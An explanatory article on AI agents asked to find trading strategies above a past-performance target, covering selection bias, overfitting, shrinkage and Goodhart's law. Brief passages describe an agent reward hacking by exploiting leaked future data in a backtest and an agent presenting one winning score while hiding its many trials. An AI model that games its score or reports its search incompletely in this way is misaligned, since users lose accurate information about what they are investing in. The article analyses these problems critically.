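# Setting AI agents' goals by past performance: selection bias, overfitting and what finance's corrections can fix

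## What does it mean to set an agent's goal by past performance?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. The user has to tell the agent what counts as success, and a convenient way is to name a statistic and the level it should reach. The statistic often measures past performance, such as an error rate or an investment return. But if someone tries many options against the same past data and keeps the one with the best figure, part of that figure is luck that will not repeat. Investors ran into this problem long before they had AI agents, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from finance.

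A user might ask an agent to find a trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio above 1.5 on the last five years of data. The Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966, measures return per unit of risk. It is the strategy's average return minus the return on a risk-free asset such as a government bill, divided by the standard deviation of the strategy's returns, which measures how much they vary around their average. A strategy that returned 13% a year while bills paid 4%, with a standard deviation of 6%, had a Sharpe ratio of (13 − 4) / 6, or 1.5. Analysts normally calculate the ratio from daily or monthly returns and convert it to yearly terms so they can compare strategies that trade at different speeds. A ratio of 1.5 is high. Between 1976 and 2017 the US stock market had a ratio of 0.49, and Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which has one of the most admired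 records in investing, had 0.79.

Ordinary investors can now make requests like this one. In May 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated trading accounts. One of its examples was a trader who tests a strategy on past prices and then deploys it (Robinhood, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by late September, when the company announced agents built into its app, "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers" (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a wider release, to all of the company's roughly 29 million customers within the week.

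### From the request to a reported score

The agent needs candidates to try. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use as an illustration a popular family of strategies that own a share whenever its average price over the last *m* days is higher than its average over the last *n* days, where *m* is less than *n*. Somebody has to pick *m* and *n*, and ten values of one and twenty of the other already make 200 versions.

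To score a version, the agent runs a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data. The backtest goes through five years of prices day by day, buys and sells according to the rule, records the profits and losses, and calculates the Sharpe ratio at the end. Each candidate the agent scores is a trial, even if the agent never mentions it. Scoring many candidates on the same data is called multiple testing.

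Because the agent used those five years to choose its strategy, they are in-sample data. The user could create out-of-sample data, which plays no part in the choice, by letting the agent search only the first four years and then testing the winning strategy on the fifth, the holdout. Bailey and colleagues point out that a holdout is hard to trust when the researcher had access to the full sample. They mention two analysts, Leinweber and Sisk, who avoided this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish, six months later, how it had performed since.

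Suppose the best of the 200 versions scores 1.6 and the agent reports it. Each five-year score reflects both the strategy's lasting quality and its luck in those years. Picking the highest score favours versions that were lucky, so the winner's score overstates its quality on average. This overstatement, called selection bias, grows with the number of versions tried.

Overfitting is a fault in the strategy itself, which fits accidents of the sample that do not recur in new data. Suppose the agent sees that its best version lost heavily in 2022, when US inflation passed 8% and share prices fell, so it adds a rule to hold nothing whenever inflation is that high. The score rises because of a single episode. Bailey and colleagues describe a human researcher doing much the same, adjusting a system's parameters to remove specific recommendations that she knows lost money. In practice overfitting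 and selection bias tend to occur together, since adding the inflation rule is one more trial and the agent keeps the rule because it scored well. But selection bias can also occur without any tuning. An agent could take 200 ready-made strategies from textbooks, score them unchanged and report the best score, which would still carry selection bias.

### The target and the true objective

The user in the example wants good returns from the day the money is invested, which is the true objective. The agent is instead given a target, a Sharpe ratio above 1.5 computed on the last five years of prices. The target stands in for the true objective because nobody can compute a statistic on returns that have not happened yet.

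The Sharpe ratio has undergone the same substitution. *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* (Kidd, 2011) recounts that Sharpe designed it as a forecasting tool, which divided the return an investor expected by the volatility the investor expected. Over the years, users began to calculate it from actual past returns instead, but kept the name. So when an agent reports that a strategy "has a Sharpe ratio of 1.6", the phrase could describe either a forecast or past performance. The agent has calculated the ratio from past returns, but a user about to invest will probably read it as a forecast.

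A strategy's past performance can be a poor guide to what the user wants for reasons unrelated to how many strategies the agent tried. Markets change, and Kidd cautions that one cannot assume the future will closely resemble the past. The Sharpe ratio can also miss something the user cares about, since it penalises large gains as much as large losses. Kidd considers it unsuitable for strategies with lopsided returns, such as those many hedge funds run. Selection bias would open a gap between the target and the true objective even if the next five years followed the same laws as the last five and the Sharpe ratio captured everything the user wanted.

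As a simplified case, suppose all 200 candidates have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, roughly the stock market's own long-run figure, and luck affects each one independently. Over five years some will score below zero and some above 1, and the chance that at least one passes 1.5 is about nine in ten. The agent finds one that scored 1.6, reports that score and stops. It used correct prices, included trading costs, got the arithmetic right and withheld nothing the user had asked for. The strategy would have earned what the report claims at those prices. But if its returns have a standard deviation of 6% a year, a user who takes the 1.6 at face value expects to earn 9.6 percentage points a year above the risk-free rate, when the true expected figure is 3.

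So an agent can follow the instruction exactly and still disappoint the user. Picking the top scorer can make sense, because when candidates differ in quality, as real ones do, the winner is usually a better choice than one drawn at random. But it is a mistake to treat the winner's past score as a forecast of its future performance.

An instruction to find something above a given level makes this worse because it works as a stopping rule. The searcher carries on until a candidate passes and is not asked to say how long that took. Bailey and colleagues imagine a researcher whose employer wants a strategy that has a Sharpe ratio above 2.0 and passes a standard statistical check for overfitting, one that wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time. After only about 20 attempts, she can expect to have a specification that passes the check by accident, and with more searching she will have one that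 also clears 2.0. The check does not adjust for the attempts she did not mention. Asking for 2.0 instead of 1.5 makes a lucky pass less likely when the number of trials is fixed, but an agent that can easily run another thousand backtests may search for longer.

### Where selection enters

The agent's 200 versions are the most visible part of the search, but selection usually begins earlier, when the user chooses the metric, period and level. Someone who has noticed that trend-following strategies did badly six years ago and well ever since has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to ask for five years of data instead of ten. Kidd warns that one can produce a favourable information ratio (a relative of the Sharpe ratio that measures returns against a benchmark such as a share index) by picking a measurement period that includes or leaves out certain stretches. Similarly, if the user asks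 for a level of 1.5 because a friend's strategy reached it on the same five years, that target already reflects the friend's search. This problem doesn't arise when a user settles on five years because the broker supplies no more, since what the data showed didn't influence the choice.

The agent then searches over candidate strategies. Besides the averages in the example, a strategy has settings for when to enter a trade, when to take a profit, when to cut a loss, how much to stake and how long to hold, and each setting multiplies the number of possible versions. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that look for trading strategies, observes that such an agent performs dozens of implicit backtests before its operator sees a single number. The paper calls the agent's productivity "a bias amplifier" if nobody corrects for it.

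An agent that reads a disappointing result, changes a threshold and reruns the simulation has implicitly scored a new candidate, even if it logs the step as fixing a problem. A human analyst who did this for a week would at least remember the repeated attempts, but the agent's user may see only one strategy and one score.

The last place is the choice among several agents or several runs. Language models give different answers to the same request, so a careful user might send it to four agents and keep the best strategy. Each agent could accurately count its own 200 trials, and the user would still have the wrong number, because the winning score is the best of 800. If the user also repeats this for three periods and keeps the best result, that result is the best of 2,400. Nobody knows that total unless someone keeps a record across all the runs. *VST* (2026), a paper on the discovery of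 trading signals between agents, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for 20 portfolios picked as the best of 852. It cautions that choosing from so many inflates this figure, although the evaluation used a holdout.

### A lucky score and a flawed score

An agent can meet its target and fail its user in a different way, which AI researchers call reward hacking, by exploiting a flaw in how its score is computed. For example, the inflation rule from earlier depends on a figure that the US government publishes around the middle of the following month. If the data file lists the March figure under 1 March, a simulated strategy that uses the file will sell its shares about six weeks before any real investor could have known the number. This is leakage, the use of information that would not have been available at the time of the decision. If the agent discovers that rules based on this column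 score very well and builds its strategy around them, it has exploited a flaw, whether or not it recognizes that the dates are wrong.

A leaky backtest shows returns that nobody could have earned, and the strategy's score will fall if someone corrects the dates in the data file and runs it again. The lucky strategy's backtest is accurate about the past, so an audit will find no error to correct, and rerunning it on the same prices will give 1.6 again.

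Luck and leaks also need different remedies. Counting trials, or raising the bar to allow for them, addresses luck but can miss a leak. *What survives honest evaluation?* includes a deliberately leaky strategy with an absurdly high Sharpe ratio of 35, which easily passed two of finance's standard statistical checks for lucky backtests. It passed because those checks test for chance, and chance contributes very little to a score that high. Catching the leak requires controlling what data the agent can see at each simulated date, but even strict control does not correct for the other 199 candidates.

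## How much does picking the best of many inflate a score?

The luck in a winning score depends on how many candidates the agent scored and how far luck can move any one score. The simplest case is a search in which every candidate is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, because then the winner's whole score is luck.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Over a long enough sample, Sharpe ratios calculated over *y* years follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the strategy's true ratio. Bailey and colleagues take the variance of that curve from the financial economist Andrew Lo. It is (1 + SR²/2q) / y, where SR is the true yearly ratio and q is the number of returns per year. If SR is zero, q drops out, and the standard deviation of the estimate (its standard error) is 1/√y, or about 0.45 for five years. Switching from monthly to daily prices therefore doesn't make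 the estimate more precise for a strategy whose true ratio is zero, but adding more years does.

Now suppose the agent scores N worthless strategies and luck affects each one independently. The expected score of the best is roughly the standard error multiplied by

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The constant e is about 2.718, and γ, the Euler–Mascheroni constant, is about 0.577.

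The formula combines two levels, a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)). A single draw exceeds a with probability 1/N, so all N draws stay below a with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% when N is large. They all stay below b about 69% of the time. The expected maximum lies between the two levels. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many normal draws, (maximum − a)/(b − a) approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose average is γ. The expected maximum is therefore about a + γ(b − a), which rearranges to K(N). The approximation is close even for small searches. For ten draws it gives 1.57, and the exact answer is 1.54.

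| Worthless strategies tried | K(N) | Expected best score on five years of data | Years of data at which the expected best is 1.0 | Years at which it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 2.77 | 1.24 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 | 6.6 |

A search of only ten strategies produces almost half the inflation of a search of a thousand. The expected best rises slowly after that, and an agent would need to try about 1,400 worthless strategies to expect a best ratio of 1.5 on five years of data. A program can do this with far less work than a person. In the earlier example, where 200 strategies each had a true ratio of 0.5, luck adds 1.24, so the expected best is 1.74. The agent reported 1.6, which is slightly worse than expected from such a search.

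The last two columns show what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length, which is how many years of data it takes to bring the expected best score of N worthless strategies down to a score S. Rearranging the formula gives (K(N)/S)² years. Their simpler upper bound is 2 ln(N)/S², which for 45 trials and S = 1 gives 7.6 years, compared with 5 from the full formula.

In their best-known example, a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent configurations, and one with two years no more than about seven. They write that a researcher who tries more than 45 on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1.0 among worthless strategies. That is too strong, because the chance that the best of 45 worthless strategies exceeds 1.0 is about 44%. The chance passes one half at 55 strategies and reaches 92% at 200. But a limit of 45 isn't very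 safe either, since it leaves a 44% chance of being fooled, and Bailey and colleagues themselves describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but real candidates share much of their luck. Two moving-average rules that differ by a day will produce nearly the same trades. Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of randomly generated prices, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss limit and whether the rule bet on a rise or a fall. The best version scored 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. If the 8,800 versions had been independent, the expected best would have been about 1.9. The expected best is 1.27 for about 100 independent trials, so 100 is an estimate of the effective number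 of trials in that search, though a rough one because it rests on a single run.

In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) ran a similar search 400 times on different random prices. The winners' ratios centred on 0.9 in-sample, but on zero when tested on new random prices.

### What the winner is worth

Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is some evidence of a good strategy. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of an agent's candidates follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. Most candidates are then close to useless, and about one in forty has a true Sharpe ratio above 0.4. Five years of data add luck with a standard deviation of 0.45. If quality and luck are independent, their variances add, giving 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.49. The expected best score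 among 100 candidates is 2.53 × 0.49, or 1.24.

Quality accounts for 0.04 of the 0.24, which is one-sixth. When both distributions are normal, the same fraction applies to each individual score, so the best estimate of any candidate's true ratio is one-sixth of what it scored. The winner that measured 1.24 is worth about 0.2. More generally,

estimate = m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where m is the average true quality of the candidates, τ is the standard deviation of their true quality and σ is the standard error of a score. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the average.

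In this example, the agent gains little by testing more candidates. The best of 1,000 would score 1.59 and have a true value of 0.27, so a search ten times as large raises the score by 0.35 but the true value by only 0.06. More data would help more than a larger search. With 20 years of prices, the best of 100 would score only 0.76 but have a true value of 0.34. A user comparing the two reports would probably prefer the strategy that scored 1.59, even though its true value is lower.

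Decision analysts call this selection bias the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006), *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example has three options, each estimated with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. This expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulation. With true values 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22), and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. With true values 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

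The curse inflates the winner's estimated score, but it doesn't make picking the winner a bad decision, as Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*. In the trading example, shrinkage cuts every score by the same fraction, so the ranking doesn't change and the top scorer is still the best choice. Its expected true ratio is only 0.2, but a strategy drawn at random has an expected ratio of zero, and even someone who knew every true ratio could expect only about 0.5 from the best of the 100.

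The top scorer may not be the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one strategy scored 1.6 on two years of data and another scored 1.0 on ten years. With the same spread of true quality, the formula gives an estimate of 0.12 for the two-year strategy and 0.29 for the ten-year strategy, so the strategy with the lower score is the better choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy handles cases like this one by adjusting each estimate before comparing the options.

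Picking the best past performer can also lead to worse results later if luck tends to reverse. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose accumulated profit drifts back towards a fixed level, and found that the better a version did in the first half of the data, the worse it did in the second. They think most hedge fund returns depend on past returns in this way to some extent. But they built the reversal into their simulation, so it can't show how often real strategies behave like this.

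### Does the number of trials matter?

The shrinkage formula doesn't include N, so a strategy that scored 1.24 in the only backtest anyone ran gets the same estimate, 0.2, as one that scored 1.24 as the best of 100. This looks like a mistake, because picking the best of N inflates the score, and statisticians have argued about it for decades.

Frequentist statistics judges a method by how often it would go wrong if people used it repeatedly, so the size of the search matters a great deal. A single worthless strategy has about a 0.3% chance of scoring 1.24 on five years of data. The expected best of 100 worthless strategies is 1.13, so 1.24 is then unremarkable, and after 1,000 trials it is less than luck alone would be expected to produce. (The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, builds on this comparison.)

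A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true value before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that the posterior already takes all the data into account, so it makes no difference whether someone chose a quantity in advance or noticed it because it ranked highest. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrates this by simulating groups of ten drug compounds, with noise that had four times the variance of the true effects. In 500 runs Senn drew one compound at random, and in another 500 took the one with the highest measurement. In theory, each extra unit of measured effect should raise the expected true effect by 0.2 units. The simulation gave 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners. Picking winners produced more high measurements, but a given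 measurement predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

This is because the prior in this example already describes the whole population of compounds, so measuring nine more teaches the analyst nothing new about it. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) deal with the same issue in A/B tests, the randomized experiments that companies run on their products. They prove that selection leaves the posterior unchanged if one can treat the true effects and the data as draws from a joint distribution.

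Dawid's argument holds, but it needs the right prior, and a user with a trading agent is unlikely to have one. If the user thinks the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 0.2, the estimate for a score of 1.24 is 0.69, more than three times what it should be. Choosing a very wide prior out of caution makes the error worse, because it hardly shrinks the score. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) notes that such priors lead to much the same conclusions as taking the data at face value. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, calls them "infinitely informative about themselves". They are vague about any one drug but imply exact knowledge of how effects vary across all drugs, and one might need hundreds or thousands of true effects to justify that.

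Senn's 2008 paper also covers the case where the compounds belong to a class whose average effect is uncertain. The other compounds' measurements then affect the winner's estimate. In one example, the winner measures 3, which on its own would give an estimate of 2. Suppose the analyst learns that 99 other compounds in the class averaged 1. By Senn's formula, the estimate falls to about 1.6 if compounds within a class are much alike (a fifth of the prior variance lies within classes), but rises to about 2.2 if they differ widely (four-fifths). A long list of trials therefore doesn't always count against the winner, because losers that did fairly well are a good sign about the class.

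Unlike the analyst in that example, a user who receives one strategy and one score from an agent can't see the losers' results or even their average. Senn simulated this case too. When the class average was uncertain, the same measurement no longer implied the same true effect, on average, for a winner as for a compound drawn at random. At a typical winning score, the winner's true effect was lower on average. The user therefore has to allow for the number of trials even in a Bayesian analysis.

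A full list of scores would be more useful than a count, but it would still leave the winner's true ratio uncertain. Take the earlier search of 100 candidates, and suppose the user knows that luck contributes a variance of 0.20. The scores will have a total variance of about 0.24, which suggests that true quality contributes 0.04. But with 100 scores, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.034. The data would be consistent with candidates that are all equally good, or with true ratios that have a standard deviation as large as 0.33. The winner's true ratio could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4.

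Bayesians also have to adjust for selection when the search is over data instead of candidates. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* describes a hypothetical drug company that publishes an experiment only when few patients fail to respond. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, reports the key distinction for such cases, which is that selection matters to the Bayesian if every experiment has the same true success rate, but not if each has its own, drawn afresh from the prior. An agent that tests one strategy on twenty periods and reports the best one is like a company that tests one drug twenty times.

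The frequentist comparison needs an honest count of trials, adjusted for those that resemble each other. Even then, it only shows whether luck could explain the score, not what the winner is worth. But the count can be rough. If there were 1,000 trials, someone who believes there were 100 sets the bar 0.33 too low, while someone who believes there was only one, and so expects luck to add nothing, sets it 1.46 too low. For a user with no reliable prior, an approximate count is far better than none, and the losing scores are worth asking for too.

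### When errors have heavy tails

With normally distributed luck, searching harder always adds some true quality, even if only the increase from 0.21 to 0.27 above. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it may add none when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper is mostly about training language models, but one of its theorems covers plain selection by score.

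Write a candidate's score as V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. The theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential. This means that, for very high levels, the sum of two independent errors exceeds the level about twice as often as a single error does. In practice a large sum then nearly always comes from one huge error. Lognormal and power-law distributions have this property.
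- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. Formally, for some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the candidates that score at least t approaches the average of all candidates as t rises. An extreme score almost certainly results from an extreme error, which carries no information about quality because the two are independent. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true value of the selected candidates instead grows without bound as t rises if X is independent of V, X's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has a finite average but no upper limit.

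Software bugs are a plausible source of huge errors in backtests. The leaky strategy in section one, for example, had a Sharpe ratio of 35. Suppose one candidate in a thousand has a bug, and the other numbers are the same as in the example above. Suppose also that bugs inflate scores by large and widely varying amounts, so that whenever a search includes buggy candidates, it picks the one with the most inflated score. A search of 10 candidates then yields a winner worth 0.13 on average, and a search of 100 yields 0.19. With 1,000 candidates the figure drops to about 0.10, because there is a 63% chance that at least one has a bug. With 10,000 it is close to zero. An agent with these candidates should stop searching early or, better, find the bugs.

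Market returns are heavy-tailed, but this matters less for a Sharpe ratio than for raw profit. One enormous daily gain raises both the average return and the standard deviation that divides it, so it can't push the ratio very high. Total profit has no similar limit. Kwa and colleagues discuss a trading agent rewarded for profit, and warn that capping the reward to avoid heavy tails would remove the agent's incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. They also examined two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed.

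Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, true values follow a normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only middling candidates have any error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates with lucky errors, because excellent candidates are much rarer, and the average true value of the selected candidates goes to zero. Something similar could happen if the agent's most mediocre strategies also had the shortest price histories.

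Selection can even do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization stops helping, from a strong form, in which it lowers the true value, and associates the strong form with heavier-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true values and constructs a case where large errors go with low true values. In that case, the true value falls towards zero however heavy the error's tail is, and falls faster when the tail is lighter.

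## What does the agent inherit from the user's own choice of metric?

Users have often been searching for a while before the agent runs its first backtest, and a count of the agent's trials leaves that search out. Suppose a user tests 45 versions of a trading rule on the last five years of prices, and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. That is about what the best of 45 worthless strategies would score. The user then asks an agent to beat 1.0 on the same five years, and the agent tries 100 strategies.

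Leaving the user's 45 strategies out of the full search of 145 lowers the score expected from luck alone by only 0.06. By the expected-maximum formula, the best of 145 worthless strategies scores 1.19 on average, and the best of the agent's 100 would score 1.13 if all were worthless.

### A target made of luck

The user's search does more harm through the target it produced. The simple rule that reached a ratio of 1.0 may have done so by luck, so the target may be harder to meet than it looks, and the agent's candidates would then need luck too. A worthless strategy has about a 1.3% chance of scoring above 1.0 on five years of data, so there is a 72% chance that at least one of 100 worthless strategies beats the target.

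The result is similar when candidates differ in quality. Suppose again that their true ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The strategies that pass a target of 1.0 then score 1.18 on average, but their true ratios average only 0.20. The target also rejects most of the good candidates. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.4, better than about 39 in 40 candidates, has only a 9% chance of passing. Mudd and colleagues note that the bias in a selected estimate grows with the selection threshold as well as with the noise. In this example, raising the target from 0.5 to 1.0 adds 0.35 of luck to the average passing score and only 0.07 of quality.

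An agent asked to beat a strategy may well start by modifying it, and then the user's uncounted trials matter a great deal. Suppose the original and every modified version are worthless, and the luck in each version has a correlation of 0.9 with the luck in the original. Each version then has an expected score of 0.9 and about a 30% chance of beating the original's score of 1.0, so the agent needs three or four tries on average. The best of three independent worthless strategies would be expected to score only 0.38. A score just above 1.0 is therefore ordinary once the user's 45 trials are included, although it looks impressive if only the agent's tries are counted.

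Even an agent that starts afresh benefits from searching more widely. The best ratio among 100 worthless strategies is on average 0.13 higher than the best among 45, and the user could easily mistake that difference for progress. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on A/B tests, distinguishes the overstatement in a winner's estimate from regret, the amount by which the winner's true value falls short of the best option's. If all 145 strategies are worthless, the user has no regret, because no other choice would have been better, but still expects a ratio above 1.0 when the true ratio is zero.

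### What the agent cannot see

The request gives the agent one metric, one period and one level, and leaves out the 44 versions that lost. *What survives honest evaluation?* proposes that an agent keep a trial ledger, a complete record of its own search. The ledger would cover the agent's 100 trials but not the versions the user tried over the weekend.

Asking the user how many trials they ran helps only if they ran any. Someone who looks at a price chart, notices long trends and asks for a trend-following strategy has run no backtests. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) restates the argument that applies here, which statisticians call the garden of forking paths. Choices that depend on the data can invalidate a significance test even if the researcher runs only one, because different data would have led to a different test. Methods that judge an agent's finding by replaying the agent don't cover this either,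 since they assume that the prompt was fixed before its writer saw the data.

Such choices can reverse a result. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses FinMem, a trading agent whose reported gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares became a loss of 22.04% over a slightly different and equally defensible period. The loss figure also includes trading costs, so the choice of period may not explain the whole reversal.

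*Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) measures the effect more systematically, by running many combinations of reasonable research choices and treating all the results as multiple tests. Researchers commonly call a return pattern significant when its t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error, is above about 2. The paper's method raises that threshold to at least 8.2, which few published patterns pass. The user's ratio of 1.0 over five years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.2. However, the 8.2 threshold suits someone who could have picked any of those combinations, and would be too strict for a user who compared three periods.

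The agent also doesn't know why the user chose five years. The broker may have only five years of data, or the user may want to leave out a bad sixth year, and the request could be worded the same way in both cases.

The data may also have survivorship bias, which means it leaves out companies or funds that failed. *Toward Reliable Evaluation* cites an estimate that this adds 0.9% a year to the measured returns of mutual funds, and more for individual shares. An extra 0.9% would add 0.15 to the Sharpe ratio of any strategy with a standard deviation of 6% a year. A user can introduce the bias with an ordinary request, such as asking for a strategy that trades the companies in the S&P 500. If the agent uses today's list for a backtest that starts five years ago, it trades companies that the index added later because they grew. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market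 in Long Run?* (2025) calls this "preinclusion bias", a term from Garcia and Gould.

Survivorship bias helps some strategies more than others. A rule that buys shares after a steep fall scores much better on a dataset that leaves out the companies that never recovered. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that when options have different biases, choosing the highest score selects for bias as well as luck. The agent can check for survivorship bias by looking in the dataset for companies that went bankrupt during the period, but it has no comparable way to discover the versions the user discarded.

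### When the choice carries knowledge

The user may have chosen well. Somebody who has worked in shipping for twenty years and asks for strategies that trade shipping companies might know something about that market that prices don't yet reflect. In the shrinkage formula, such knowledge raises *m*, the average true quality of the candidates. A score of 1.0 implies a true ratio of about 0.17 if *m* is zero, but about 0.58 if the user's knowledge raises *m* to 0.5. A user with real knowledge would therefore be right to object if the target were dismissed as luck.

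But it is hard to tell from the user's explanation whether the knowledge is real. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tested how much a published explanation adds to a good past record. It matched about 200 predictors of stock returns from academic papers with predictors mined from 29,000 accounting ratios by searching for t-statistics above 2. Both groups were scaled to earn 1% a month in the original sample. After that sample ended, the published predictors kept 53% of that return and the mined ones 51%. Predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for bearing risk did no better than mined ones, and if anything did worse.

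Choosing by past performance did find something real, since about half of the return persisted, but peer-reviewed reasoning added very little. The study covers papers from 1973 to 2016, whose authors had usually seen the returns before they published an explanation, so it is weaker evidence about reasons that someone wrote down before seeing the returns.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a comparison in which one training method won on validation accuracy at a matched step and another won on the highest reward within the budget. Anyone who picks the metric after seeing those results can make either method the winner, which the guide calls "a reward hack you run on yourself". It recommends fixing the metric and the budget before the comparison starts, which is a form of pre-registration.

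If it is too late for that, fresh data can still separate knowledge from luck. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a search, in simulated robotics, for a better automated method of writing reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behaviour during training. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one led an existing method by more than 0.2. Like the user's 1.0, that lead could easily have been partly luck. But the researchers then compared methods on 21 tasks, and the ranking of the methods held up when they excluded the seven tasks used during development.

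However, fresh data can't show that the user chose the right metric. In the same paper, nine of 67 learned policies on two humanoid tasks earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were co-authors, but the videos included robots flailing when they should have been walking.

Investors also have to wait for new data. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of returns is about 1.0, so a year can barely distinguish a strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 from a worthless one. After four years, the two are two standard errors apart. The user could test the strategy sooner on prices from a market they have never looked at, provided their reason for the strategy applies there too.

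### Choosing a metric from past results

Technology companies face the same choice of metric, but they have a longer record to learn from. They want to know how a product change affects users in the long run, but measuring that takes too long, so they judge each A/B test by a proxy metric that responds sooner. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose the proxy using past tests that have both short-term and long-term measurements.

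Their model treats each test as a draw from a common population. Every test has a true effect on the long-term outcome and a true effect on the proxy, and the company observes each with some error. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise / spread)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, noise is the variance of the proxy's measurement error, and spread is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests. A good proxy therefore has to move with the long-term outcome and be measurable in the test at hand.

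Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users in a test, so the best proxy depends on the test's size. In an invented example, metric A has ρ = 0.8, and its noise in a test with a million users is nine times its spread. Metric B has ρ = 0.4, and its noise in the same test equals its spread. The qualities are 0.25 for A and 0.28 for B, so B is the better proxy even though it is less relevant. With ten million users, A's quality rises to 0.58 and B's only to 0.38, so A is better.

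In the trading example, ρ is 1 for the Sharpe ratio if the future follows the same laws as the past. With five years of data, noise is 0.20 and spread is 0.04, so the same formula gives a quality of 0.41. Twenty years would give 0.67. A user with a short price history might do better with a less complete statistic that is easier to measure, such as trading costs.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several metrics into one, with weights that maximize the quality of the combination. This problem has the same mathematical form as choosing a portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. Each metric corresponds to an asset, its covariance with the long-term outcome to the asset's return, and the variation in its measured effects to risk. Two metrics that move together won't both get large weights, just as an investor wouldn't put everything into two similar shares.

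Estimating ρ requires care because errors in the two metrics are often correlated. If a test happens to assign more active users to one group, both the proxy and the long-term outcome will look better there. In one synthetic example, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2. The errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the raw measurements have a correlation of about 0.53. A company that relied on the raw measurements would greatly overrate the proxy. The method therefore fits a statistical model that separates true effects from errors before it chooses the weights.

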